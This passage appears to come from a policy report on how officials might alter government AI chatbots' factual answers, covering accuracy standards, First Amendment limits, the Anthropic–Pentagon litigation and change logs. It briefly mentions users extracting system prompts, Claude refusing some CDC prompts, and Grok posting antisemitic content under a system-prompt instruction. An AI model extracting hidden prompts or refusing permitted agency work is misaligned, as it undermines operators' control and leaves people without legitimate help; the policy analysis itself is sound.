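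A single edited CDC page would probably affect models much less through training than China's media system does. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text with consistent wording, in a language that models see little of and that few people use outside one country. Their smaller study of 41 official vaccine schedules suggests that health agencies can influence models too, but English has many other sources on vaccines. Those sources offer much less protection when a model retrieves pages to answer a question, because it may receive the edited page and little else.

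### Four possible standards

If an answer can match an official page and still be wrong, a contract or policy that requires accuracy has to name some other standard. Four are plausible, and they would lead to different answers about vaccines and autism:

| Standard | Answer on vaccines and autism | Who could capture the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Current agency statements | Studies have not ruled out a link | Whoever controls the agency's website |
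| Expert assessments | The evidence is against a link for the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and thinner for some others | Officials who appoint or fund the experts |
| Peer-reviewed studies | Large studies have found no link, but a few papers claim one | Anyone who can pay for papers, or who selects them |
| A record of the disagreement | The CDC's position and the research against it, with sources for both | Anyone who can start a dispute |

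Agency statements are easy to check, and for many questions there is no better source. The passport fee is one example, because only the government can set it. Government records can also contradict the officials in charge. President Trump claimed that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under President Biden. Legum reported that America.gov's chatbot replied with the official count of farm bankruptcies in 2023, which was 139. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted by The Straits Times, found the site's early answers generally evidence-based, even when government records contradicted the administration.

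This standard fails once officials change the records. Doctors can then look elsewhere for guidance, but a chatbot restricted to federal pages cannot. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many pediatricians no longer direct families to the CDC and that some are writing their own guidance.

Expert assessments, such as those of the National Academies or the IPCC, are better suited to scientific questions. A panel reviews the research as a whole, explains its reasoning and answers outside reviewers. But assessments are slow. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. It found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link for vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A chatbot that relied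 on that report alone would miss more than a decade of later research.

Officials can also change an expert body by changing its members. HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026) announced eight additions to a panel that recommends screening tests and other preventive care. The appointments show how quickly a health secretary can alter a body that a contract might name as its standard, though they don't prove that the panel's advice will get worse. In October 2026 the administration was still contesting the court ruling against Kennedy's appointments to the CDC's vaccine committee, according to Viral Truths, a website that collects vaccine news.

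The IPCC is harder for one government to control. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which gives politicians some influence over the wording, but a change needs the agreement of many countries with conflicting interests.

Using the peer-reviewed literature directly would keep answers more current. One Danish study of more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism, found no significant difference in autism risk between children who had the MMR vaccine and those who did not. The CDC's revised page omits this study from its summary of the MMR evidence, according to KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025).

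But peer review checks papers one at a time and doesn't weigh them against each other. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism passed peer review, and *The Lancet* did not retract it until 2010. A chatbot that treated every published paper as reliable would have repeated the paper's claim for 12 years. Someone has to decide which papers a chatbot should rely on, and that person could slant its answers without misquoting any of them.

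Recording the disagreement has the advantage of openness. The chatbot could explain that the CDC changed its page in November 2025, quote the new position and cite the studies against it. An agency might also accept this more easily than a chatbot that ignored its website. The danger is false balance, because an official could make a settled question look disputed just by editing a page. Seitz and Armour reported that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link by August 2026, so giving his position equal weight would mislead readers. The record therefore has to state which side the evidence supports, and deciding that requires one of the other standards.

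The standard for accuracy should probably depend on the question. Agency records can settle what a benefit pays, and certified results who won an election. For scientific findings, the default should be the latest assessment by a body whose members the agency doesn't appoint, updated with major studies published since. If the agency's own page differs from that assessment, the model should report the difference too. An agency should choose the standards before anyone sees the model's answers, or officials could pick whichever standard gave the answer they wanted.

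### Honest uncertainty and manufactured doubt

Vought's memorandum requires models to acknowledge uncertainty, but it doesn't define the "reliable information" this depends on or give anyone the job of judging it. This matters because an honest scientist and an official trying to create doubt can both write "may" or "likely". Consider two sentences about the human cause of recent warming:

- **Version A:** "Human activity caused about 1.07°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, and the likely range is 0.8 to 1.3°C."
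- **Version B:** "Human activity may have contributed to recent warming, although scientists are still debating how much."

When two statements both acknowledge uncertainty, a reader can test them by finding the exact claim each expression of doubt applies to and comparing that doubt with the level of certainty given for the claim in the latest assessment.

In Version A, the doubt is about the amount of warming. Its figures come from the IPCC's 2021 assessment, which put the observed warming over the same period at 1.06°C. In Version B, "may" applies to whether humans contributed at all. Version B fails because the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet. Its second half is technically true, since scientists still study the exact amount, but a reader could easily conclude that the human share might be close to zero.

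The date of the assessment matters as well. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely", meaning a probability of 66 to 90 percent, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It judged a mainly human cause "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely", or at least 95 percent, in 2013. "Humans have probably caused most of the recent warming" was therefore a fair summary in 2001 but too weak by 2013. Some of Philip Cooney's edits look less unreasonable when compared with the assessment of his time, but his deletion of the National Research Council's central finding still fails the test.

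A chatbot can also fail the test by being too confident. In 2021 the IPCC had low confidence in any long-term trend in the total number of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes. A chatbot that stated as fact that warming had already made hurricanes more frequent would fail, and an official who added "may" to that sentence would be correcting it.

The CDC's phrase "have not ruled out" is harder to test because the agency doesn't state how large an effect it means. The Danish study's 95 percent confidence interval for the MMR vaccine ran from a 15 percent lower risk of autism to a 2 percent higher one. "Not ruled out" could mean that 2 percent increase or a doubling of the risk, and a parent would reasonably react very differently to each. An honest answer would give the size of the effect that remains possible and explain which vaccines scientists have studied less.

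### When the experts are wrong

Any standard based on expert assessment will sometimes require a chatbot to repeat experts' mistakes. On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted as a "FACT" that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists supported an appeal for health authorities to recognise airborne spread, but WHO's public advice did not describe it plainly until 2021. A chatbot that followed WHO would have given people a false sense of safety in badly ventilated rooms, and the test for manufactured doubt would have counted against a more cautious answer.

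This is a serious objection, and politics can make such errors worse if experts fear that admitting one will help their opponents. But giving officials control of the answer wouldn't have solved the problem, because they had no better way of knowing how the virus spread. Evidence from other scientists changed the advice, so a standard needs a way to include such evidence before the next full assessment.

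The IPCC's 2007 report warned that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date with no sound scientific basis. The IPCC acknowledged the error in January 2010 and later adopted a formal procedure for handling reported errors.

An agency could do something similar for its chatbot. Anyone could challenge an answer by submitting evidence that the current assessment had not considered, and independent reviewers would publish a reasoned reply by a fixed deadline. If the reviewers found the challenge serious, the chatbot would mention the dispute until the review ended. The scientists' appeal of July 2020 could have met the requirement for new evidence months before WHO changed its advice. The CDC's new text on autism would have been less likely to meet it, because the department relied largely on the complaint that earlier studies had not ruled out a link. Officials could still submit challenges,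 but only in public and with supporting evidence.

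## What can the government lawfully demand of an AI developer?

Even if an agency adopts a sound accuracy standard for its chatbot, an official can ask the vendor to ignore it. The First Amendment, which limits government control of private speech, gives the vendor some protection, but how much depends on what the government is doing. An agency has wide freedom to control its own chatbot's answers and somewhat less to control a product it buys. An official who threatens a developer over what it tells the public is probably acting unlawfully.

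### The government's own chatbot

The government doesn't have to be neutral when it speaks for itself. Under the government speech doctrine, a health department can campaign against smoking without giving tobacco companies equal time. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court treated the monuments in a city park as government speech, including the many supplied by private donors, because the city had chosen which ones to display.

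America.gov is in a similar position. Google and xAI made its models, but the government chose them, controls the settings and puts its own name on the site. A court would probably treat the site's answers as the government's speech, even though no official approves each one. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the Court held that the flags private groups raised outside Boston's city hall were not government speech, largely because the city had approved them for years with hardly any review. But those groups wanted to express their own messages, while Google isn't using America.gov to give its opinion on subjects such as Medicare.

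Other parts of the Constitution still apply, so an official chatbot couldn't, for instance, urge people to join a particular church. But the First Amendment doesn't require the government's statements to be true. Voters are supposed to correct a government that misleads them, which is hard if they don't know that an official changed the chatbot's answer.

### Terms of a purchase

The government can decide what its money pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar doctors in a federally funded family planning program from counselling patients about abortion, partly because the doctors could still do so outside the program.

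In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court limited the conditions Congress can attach to funding. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. Congress could choose which work to fund, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said in the rest of their work. The condition did this because a group can't sincerely profess a belief in its federal program and disown it elsewhere.

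Under this reasoning, an agency that buys a chatbot can require short answers or citations to federal pages, but it can't make the vendor adopt the agency's position on vaccines in the chatbot it sells to hospitals. The 2013 case concerned grants, so a court would have to extend it to purchases. The reasoning also might not apply if the agency asked only for a federal version and the vendor changed every version to save money, because the wider change would be the vendor's business decision.

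Contractors have some protection for their public statements too. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) involved a trash hauler who had criticised the county that hired him. The Court held that the government generally can't end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on a matter of public concern. The government can still win such a case by showing that its interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's right to speak, or that it would have ended the contract anyway.

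### Threats and requests

Officials may criticise a company's speech and try to persuade it to change, but they may not coerce it. In the leading recent case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this would be unconstitutional if true.

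To distinguish persuasion from coercion, the Court considered the official's tone, the official's power over the company, any mention of consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. None of these factors is decisive. The NRA won but did not get damages, because in 2025 an appeals court granted Vullo immunity on the ground that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

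Members of the public have a much harder time suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful, because the users had not shown that particular officials, rather than the platforms' own rules, had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. The Court also refused to let people sue merely because they wanted to hear what others had been stopped from posting.

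A developer would be in a better position than those users because it would know exactly what the official had asked for. But it might not want to sue a major customer or regulator. Its own users might be more willing to sue, but they would have to prove, without inside knowledge, that an official had caused the change.

A regulator can put great pressure on a developer even without a contract. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, citing a national security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the last restrictions eighteen days later. The dispute was about security, not factual answers, but a developer that had seen two models go offline so quickly might take even a polite request seriously. In a letter published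 by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked what legal authority officials had for any model changes they requested "formally or informally", including under threat of export controls.

### Are a model's answers speech?

These protections help a developer much less if its model's answers don't count as the developer's own speech. The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own rules, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere just because it wants a better balance of views. The Court then returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered.

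The majority left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion matters more for chatbots. She questioned whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a large language model decide which posts are hateful.

Keith Fentonmiller argues in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026) that *Moody* and an earlier ruling protecting video games already settle the matter. He objects to the Federal Trade Commission's proposal on AI accuracy, writing that what the agency calls steering is "what the Supreme Court calls editing". *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) suggests that language models are "in a sense built out of expression", including the written constitution that guides Anthropic's model Claude, but leaves open whether a claim on that basis should succeed.

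The argument against treating a chatbot's output as protected speech is that nobody at the company has written or read it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

What the government can lawfully demand may depend on how a model's output came about. A statistic that a model makes up by accident is hard to call the developer's message. A written rule that the model should follow the medical evidence on vaccines looks much more like an editorial policy, and an official would want the developer to change that rule. Courts could therefore protect the rule without deciding that everything a model generates is speech. That protection would also cover a developer that chose to slant its model's answers.

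### One request about vaccines

Suppose a company supplies a health agency's public chatbot, which answers that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. An official asks the company to make the chatbot say instead that studies have not ruled out a link, the wording the CDC adopted in November 2025.

If the official wants the change only in the federal version, the First Amendment probably doesn't prevent it. The agency could itself have put the same line in the system prompt. The company could still refuse, citing its contractual duty of accuracy, but it might lose the contract. It would have a somewhat better constitutional argument if the chatbot carried the company's brand, because readers might think the new answer is the company's view.

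Agencies sometimes have good reasons to want a special version of a model. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model suit the CDC's "mission and expertise". A disease researcher may well need answers that a company would withhold from the public, and providing them doesn't make any answer less accurate.

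Now suppose the official wants the new vaccine answer in every version, including the one the public uses at home. The official's method then matters a great deal:

| What the official does | Likely position under the First Amendment | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the wider change a condition of the contract | Probably unlawful under the 2013 ruling on HIV and AIDS funding | The company |
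| Hints at an investigation if the company refuses | Probably unlawful coercion | The company, or users who could prove the cause |
| Asks without any threat, and the company agrees | Probably lawful persuasion | Almost nobody |
| Ends the contract because the company publicly criticised the request | Possibly unlawful retaliation | The company |

An official's request may be hardest to deal with when it comes without a threat, because the agency's power to suspend the product makes a threat unnecessary. A court could take that power into account, but only if it learned of the request, which both the official and the company might prefer to keep secret.

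### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most important recent litigation between an AI developer and the government concerned how the military could use a model, not the model's factual claims. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted permission for "all lawful uses". On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

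The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company's products from defense systems. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

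On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She noted that the department had accepted the restrictions for two years and nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In a four-page memo, the government's only written rationale, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

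Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no. Lin's ruling left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another vendor. The government had broken the law by going much further, with a ban across all agencies and a boycott by contractors.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. He reasoned that the department had tolerated the advocacy for years, even awarding Anthropic a contract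 worth up to $200 million, and acted only after the company rejected a contract term.

The two courts were deciding partly different questions. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person". Lin was also judging the wider ban and boycott. But the courts clearly disagreed about motive. The timing supports Katsas's view that the refusal mattered, and Michael's memo is good evidence that the criticism mattered too.

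On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

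### What a vendor might learn from the dispute

A company told by the government to change its AI model's answer about vaccines would have a better free speech argument than Anthropic had. Anthropic refused to let a customer use its product in certain ways, and that refusal is not speech, according to Dorf on Law. A demand to change an answer in every version of the model would dictate the model's words.

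The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could make a vendor hesitate. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also let the department hear Anthropic's objections after excluding the company rather than before. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

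CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It argues that the ruling turned a law against malicious foreign spying into a way of coercing suppliers. That risk is smaller for a vaccine chatbot, because an agency may use the 2018 law only to protect national security, and a health department would struggle to show that an accurate answer about autism endangered national security.

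A vendor also has to consider the damage it could suffer before a court rules. After Trump's post, GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the health department announced that it would disable Claude. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The company won an injunction within a month, but a smaller one might have lost most of its customers by then.

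The government's lawyers cited the CDC's refused prompts from 2025 as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although Lin found no sign that the CDC had thought the limits were malicious or been unhappy with the solution. A vendor could reasonably worry that refusing a health agency's request would later be used against it in an unrelated dispute.

### No right to an accurate answer

All of these cases protect speakers, but most people who use a government chatbot only want to be told the truth. If the developer agrees to an official's request, its free speech rights don't help those users. Employees who object have separate protections, but those don't give the public a right to the correct answer either.

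People who rely on wrong official advice can also have to bear the loss themselves. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder had asked a federal employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him outdated information, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to pay him, because the law did not allow the payment. Someone who lost a benefit after following a chatbot's advice would probably get the same result.

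The Information Quality Act of 2000 comes closest to filling the gap. It requires agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish and to let affected people request corrections. But in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act gives no one a legally enforceable right to accurate information. If a health agency dictated its chatbot's answer about vaccines, a parent could request a correction, but the same agency would decide whether the answer was wrong. Congress could amend the act to let an independent body or a court review an agency's refusal to make a correction.

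## What should be disclosed when an official changes a model's answers?

Even if a parent won a correction, no federal rule would require the agency to disclose that an official had dictated the chatbot's answer. Agencies do have to make a similar disclosure when the White House changes a regulation.

*Executive Order 12866* (1993) requires agencies to send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before publishing them. After issuing a rule, the agency must tell the public "in a complete, clear, and simple manner" what substantive changes were made to the draft it sent, and must also identify the changes made at OIRA's suggestion (section 6(a)(3)(E)).

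OIRA must release the documents it exchanged with the agency. It must also keep a public log of its contacts with people outside the executive branch about a rule, including names, dates and subjects. If anyone asked for the president or vice president to consider the rule, the log must show who asked and when.

The order covers regulations, so it didn't apply to the climate research plan that Philip Cooney edited. If it had, readers could have seen the White House's changes when the government published the plan, without waiting for Rick Piltz's leak. But they might not have seen Cooney's name. Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, tells agencies to send all communication with other White House offices about a rule through OIRA, so a change from a political adviser could appear in the record as OIRA's.

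### How well did agencies comply?

Compliance was poor at first. GAO's *Regulatory Reform* (1998) examined 122 regulatory actions by four agencies. The agencies had fully documented the changes for about 26 percent of the actions, had some documentation for another 30 percent, and had none for the remaining 44 percent. Some actions in that last group may have passed through review unchanged. The order doesn't require agencies to report when that happens, so a reader who finds no documentation can't tell whether the agency made no changes or failed to record them.

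GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found better results, although it examined only 12 rules. Ten had changed during review, and the agencies generally met the disclosure requirements. But they did not consistently attribute changes to OIRA, and they disagreed about which changes were "substantive" enough to report. GAO asked the budget office to define the term and tell agencies to attribute changes clearly. The budget office replied that the ideas had merit but took no action, and GAO eventually closed the recommendations as not implemented.

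Officials have also avoided the disclosure requirement through informal review. OIRA sometimes comments on a draft before the agency submits it, and the resulting edits don't show up in a comparison between the submitted draft and the final rule. John Graham, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, argued that the order did not require agencies to disclose these edits, according to *OMB violates President's executive order on transparency in rulemaking*, a complaint by the watchdog group POGO. But the GAO found in 2003 that some agencies were already disclosing changes from informal reviews, so disclosure was evidently practical.

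The order is still in force, and President Trump extended it in 2025 to independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. Clark advises agencies to mark messages they send during a review as "deliberative and pre-decisional", the usual grounds for withholding documents under the Freedom of Information Act. OIRA still has to release what it exchanged with the agency, but nobody can sue to enforce the order.

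### Correction requests and public records

A correction request under the Information Quality Act doesn't reveal who changed the information. Under the White House budget office's guidelines, the requester can appeal if the agency refuses the request. In 2019 the budget office told agencies to answer requests within 120 days and to show it their draft replies before sending them to the requester.

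The guidelines don't cover an agency's correspondence with individuals, and an agency might argue that a chatbot's reply to one person is correspondence. A web page that the chatbot retrieves would be easier to challenge. Officials can also use the act to justify changes. The CDC cited it, by its other name, the Data Quality Act, as the reason for changing its page on vaccines and autism.

Public records law is more useful for identifying an editor, if the records survive. The National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists agency-written "algorithms, models, or code related to AI use" among likely federal records. An agency's system prompt would probably qualify, but the guidance doesn't mention system prompts, and the common uses it describes are all employees using AI for their own work, such as drafting a document.

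The guidance also lets agencies discard a record needed for less than 180 days once they have finished with it, and a record used to create a later one as soon as the later one exists. An agency might claim that one of these rules covers last week's system prompt. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) is much stricter and requires the people who run an AI system to keep all prompts and generated content as official records. That would preserve answers from before and after a change, but on a public chatbot it would also mean storing everyone's questions about their health and benefits.

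Records held by the White House are harder to get. The public can't request presidential records under the Freedom of Information Act until five years after a president leaves office. Messages about America.gov that stayed inside the White House, whose design studio built the site, may be unavailable for years. Such records may not even be preserved. *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026) reports that two senior House Democrats have pressed for records of the president's own chatbot use.

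### Publishing the system prompt

Publishing a chatbot's system prompt would expose one of the easiest kinds of interference, an instruction that someone can add in a few minutes. It would have shown whether America.gov's operators added a new rule about elections on launch day. But a published prompt doesn't show how the model was trained, which filters and retrieved documents the chatbot uses, or which model the operators chose.

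xAI has published Grok's prompts since the "white genocide" incident of May 2025, but the record was soon incomplete. In July 2025 xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts on instructions that included telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks system prompts, found that this text was missing from the published history. He recommended that the public record update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, instead of relying on someone to post it.

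The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared AI companies in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) and found that xAI was still releasing prompts regularly in November 2025. These prompts included text that xAI inserts when other organisations run Grok through their own software. An agency using Grok would need to publish that text along with its own instructions.

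In April 2026, however, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. He either overlooked xAI's record or dismissed it, so it is doubtful whether that record is complete. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, and Willison used it to compare the prompts for successive versions of Claude line by line. Google published no prompts for its leading models in 2025.

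Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. A tester can compare a model's answers with these documents, which might reveal a change made in training that would not appear in any prompt. But the documents describe the developer's intentions, and an agency can add its own instructions.

Agencies publish much less about their chatbots. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* lists each system's name, purpose, status and type of AI. GSA has published a privacy assessment of USAi, its internal AI service. Neither kind of document is designed to reveal instructions about what a system should answer.

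The Office of Personnel Management discloses more about a chatbot it released in October 2026 to answer questions about the federal workforce. According to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026), users can open a menu under each answer and see the exact database query behind it. The agency also told FedScoop which model and dataset the chatbot uses. It plans to connect the chatbot to America.gov, which could offer similar disclosure.

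Even with this openness, users can't tell from a query why a dataset lacks something. For example, the chatbot couldn't give a former official the number of probationary employees the government had dismissed in 2025, a politically awkward figure. The cause may simply be a limit of the data or the software.

### A change log

A change log is a dated public record of what someone altered in a deployed model, who altered it, at whose request and why. It adds the editor to the published text, as section 6(a)(3)(E) does for regulations. Suppose a department's public chatbot stops discussing past elections, as America.gov's did for some users in September 2026. A full entry might look like this, with every detail invented:

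| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | No. 214: system prompt, version 31 to version 32 |
| In force from | March 9, 2027, 2:10 p.m. |
| Text added | "Do not discuss past elections. Reply that this service does not provide political commentary." |
| Text removed | None |
| Requested by | The department's head of public affairs, a political appointee (named), by phone at 11:30 a.m., passing on a request from a White House press aide (named) |
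| Approved and made by | A career product manager and a contractor's engineer (both named) |
| Reason given | To keep the service out of political arguments |
| Evidence that earlier answers were wrong | None offered |
| Refusals before, per 100 attempts | Who won in 2020: 2. Who won in 2016: 1. How to register to vote: 0. How to renew a passport: 0 |
| Refusals after, per 100 attempts | Who won in 2020: 98. Who won in 2016: 97. How to register to vote: 41. How to renew a passport: 0 |
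| Notice to users | "The department has restricted questions about past elections. The National Archives publishes the official electoral votes." |
| Review date | April 8, 2027. The instruction lapses unless the department renews it publicly |

The test results show that the instruction blocks many questions about registering to vote, which a government service ought to answer. The department would want to know about this mistake whatever the motive for the change.

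The entry's line on evidence helps separate a correction from interference. If an official had pointed out that the chatbot gave the wrong vote count, the entry would cite the certified result. Here nobody claimed that the earlier answers were wrong, and naming the winner of an election isn't political commentary.

None of this would prove why the White House aide made the request, because an official can write down a harmless reason for a political decision. But reporters and investigators would know whom to ask and when the call took place.

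To keep the log complete, the software that installs a new prompt should create the entry automatically and block the change until someone has recorded who requested it and why. The log should begin before launch. Otherwise officials could have a restriction written into the first public version without a record, much as OIRA's informal edits were not marked in the draft that agencies submitted. The log should also cover changes to filters, the model, and the share of questions the model handles. It would still miss anything the developer changed in training without telling the agency.

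### Documents, requests and notices

Dated copies of the retrieval collection would show deletions, late additions and rewritten pages. They would have shown when an official chatbot began using the CDC's new text on vaccines and autism. GSA could post a list of the pages in America.gov's collection, with the date and digital fingerprint of each, rather than republish the whole collection every day. It could keep the full copies for anyone who needs to check a change. The list wouldn't show why a page changed, or whether someone had adjusted the search software to rank an unwelcome page so low that the model never received it.

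A register of officials' requests would cover interference that happens outside the agency's systems, as when an official asks a developer to change a model for all its customers. OIRA's log is a useful example, but it concentrates on lobbyists and other outsiders, and the most important requests here would come from inside government. The register should include requests that the agency or vendor refused, since repeated pressure matters even before it succeeds. Such a register would have recorded Paul Alexander's many demands to the CDC in 2020.

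Disclosure depends on someone writing the request down. Julie Kay Roberts's account of the 2:30 a.m. phone call during the Dorian dispute is uncorroborated partly because nobody kept a record. Requiring both the official and the vendor to report each request within a few days would help, because a request reported by only one of them would need explaining. GSA's contract terms may treat such requests as confidential, so the terms would need an exception for these reports. A developer that guesses what officials want and changes its model unasked would have no request to report.

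A register also can't show that a request caused a change. In its 2003 review, the GAO found that outsiders had contacted OIRA regarding 11 of 25 rules that OIRA significantly affected. In seven of those cases, OIRA's recommendations resembled the outsiders', but the auditors could not determine whether the contacts had influenced OIRA.

Users who never look at a log need a notice in the chatbot. On September 30, 2026, America.gov told Lotz, "I only answer questions about U.S. government services and official information." Yet it refused a question about what official government documents say about January 6. A proper notice would state that the operator had restricted the subject, link to the log entry and suggest another source. Notices work only for refusals, though, and users who get an answer with unwarranted doubt have no sign that anything is missing.

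### Where secrecy is justified

A system prompt might describe how the chatbot detects an attack or connects to an internal database, so security is a reasonable objection to publishing everything. An agency should be able to withhold lines about technical defences if it marks each gap and gives the full text to an inspector general, but security doesn't justify withholding an instruction about elections, vaccines or the climate. The agency also shouldn't rely on a secret prompt for its security, because users often extract prompts. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, contains instructions attributed to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

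Companies can object that their prompts and training methods are trade secrets. This is a fair argument for protecting a developer's general methods, which may have cost a lot to develop, but a much weaker one for protecting a sentence that an agency wrote or requested. Vought's memorandum already lets agencies ask vendors about system prompts, and Anthropic voluntarily publishes its own. A narrow exception to disclosure would protect what the vendor developed for its ordinary customers, but not anything it changed for an official.

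Publishing rules can also help people get around them. If a benefits chatbot's instructions listed the signs of a fraudulent claim, publishing them would help fraudsters avoid those signs. Publishing rules against helping someone make a poison carries the same risk. But a user who got around a ban on discussing the 2020 election would only learn who won, so keeping that ban secret prevents no harm. The exception should cover rules whose disclosure would help someone cause harm, and the log could still give each rule's general subject and the name of the person who requested it.

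The hardest objection to disclosure is that officials need to be able to suggest a bad idea and hear, in confidence, why it is bad. Courts protect such discussions, but in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) the Supreme Court distinguished advice given before a decision from the policy an agency adopts. An instruction that controls a public chatbot's answers is a decision, so the log can include the instruction and the requester's name without including the earlier discussion.

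Refused requests are closer to advice, so the register could list their date, office and subject after a delay of perhaps 90 days, and leave out the arguments. One drawback is that some officials would probably stop putting requests in writing. Still, OIRA's log already has to show when someone asked for the president to consider a rule, so White House involvement isn't automatically too sensitive to disclose.

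The number of changes is a practical problem. GAO (2025) counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier, and the personnel office updates its chatbot twice a month. Requiring a full entry for every spelling correction would make the important changes hard to find. But letting agencies report only "substantive" changes would repeat the dispute that weakened Executive Order 12866.

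A better rule would have software automatically record every change to a public chatbot. It would require a full entry if a political appointee or anyone outside the team that runs the chatbot requested the change, or if answers to a fixed set of factual questions changed by more than chance would explain. Internal tools that only help staff draft emails could be exempt, unless staff use them to write what the agency tells the public.

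## Could a firewall keep political officials away from factual answers?

A firewall would bar political officials from asking for a different answer, whereas a change log would only record the request and the official would still get that answer. The firewall around the CDC's weekly report was based only on custom, and it failed under pressure in 2020. Federal statistics and Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, have firewalls with more legal backing.

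### Who controls a federal statistic

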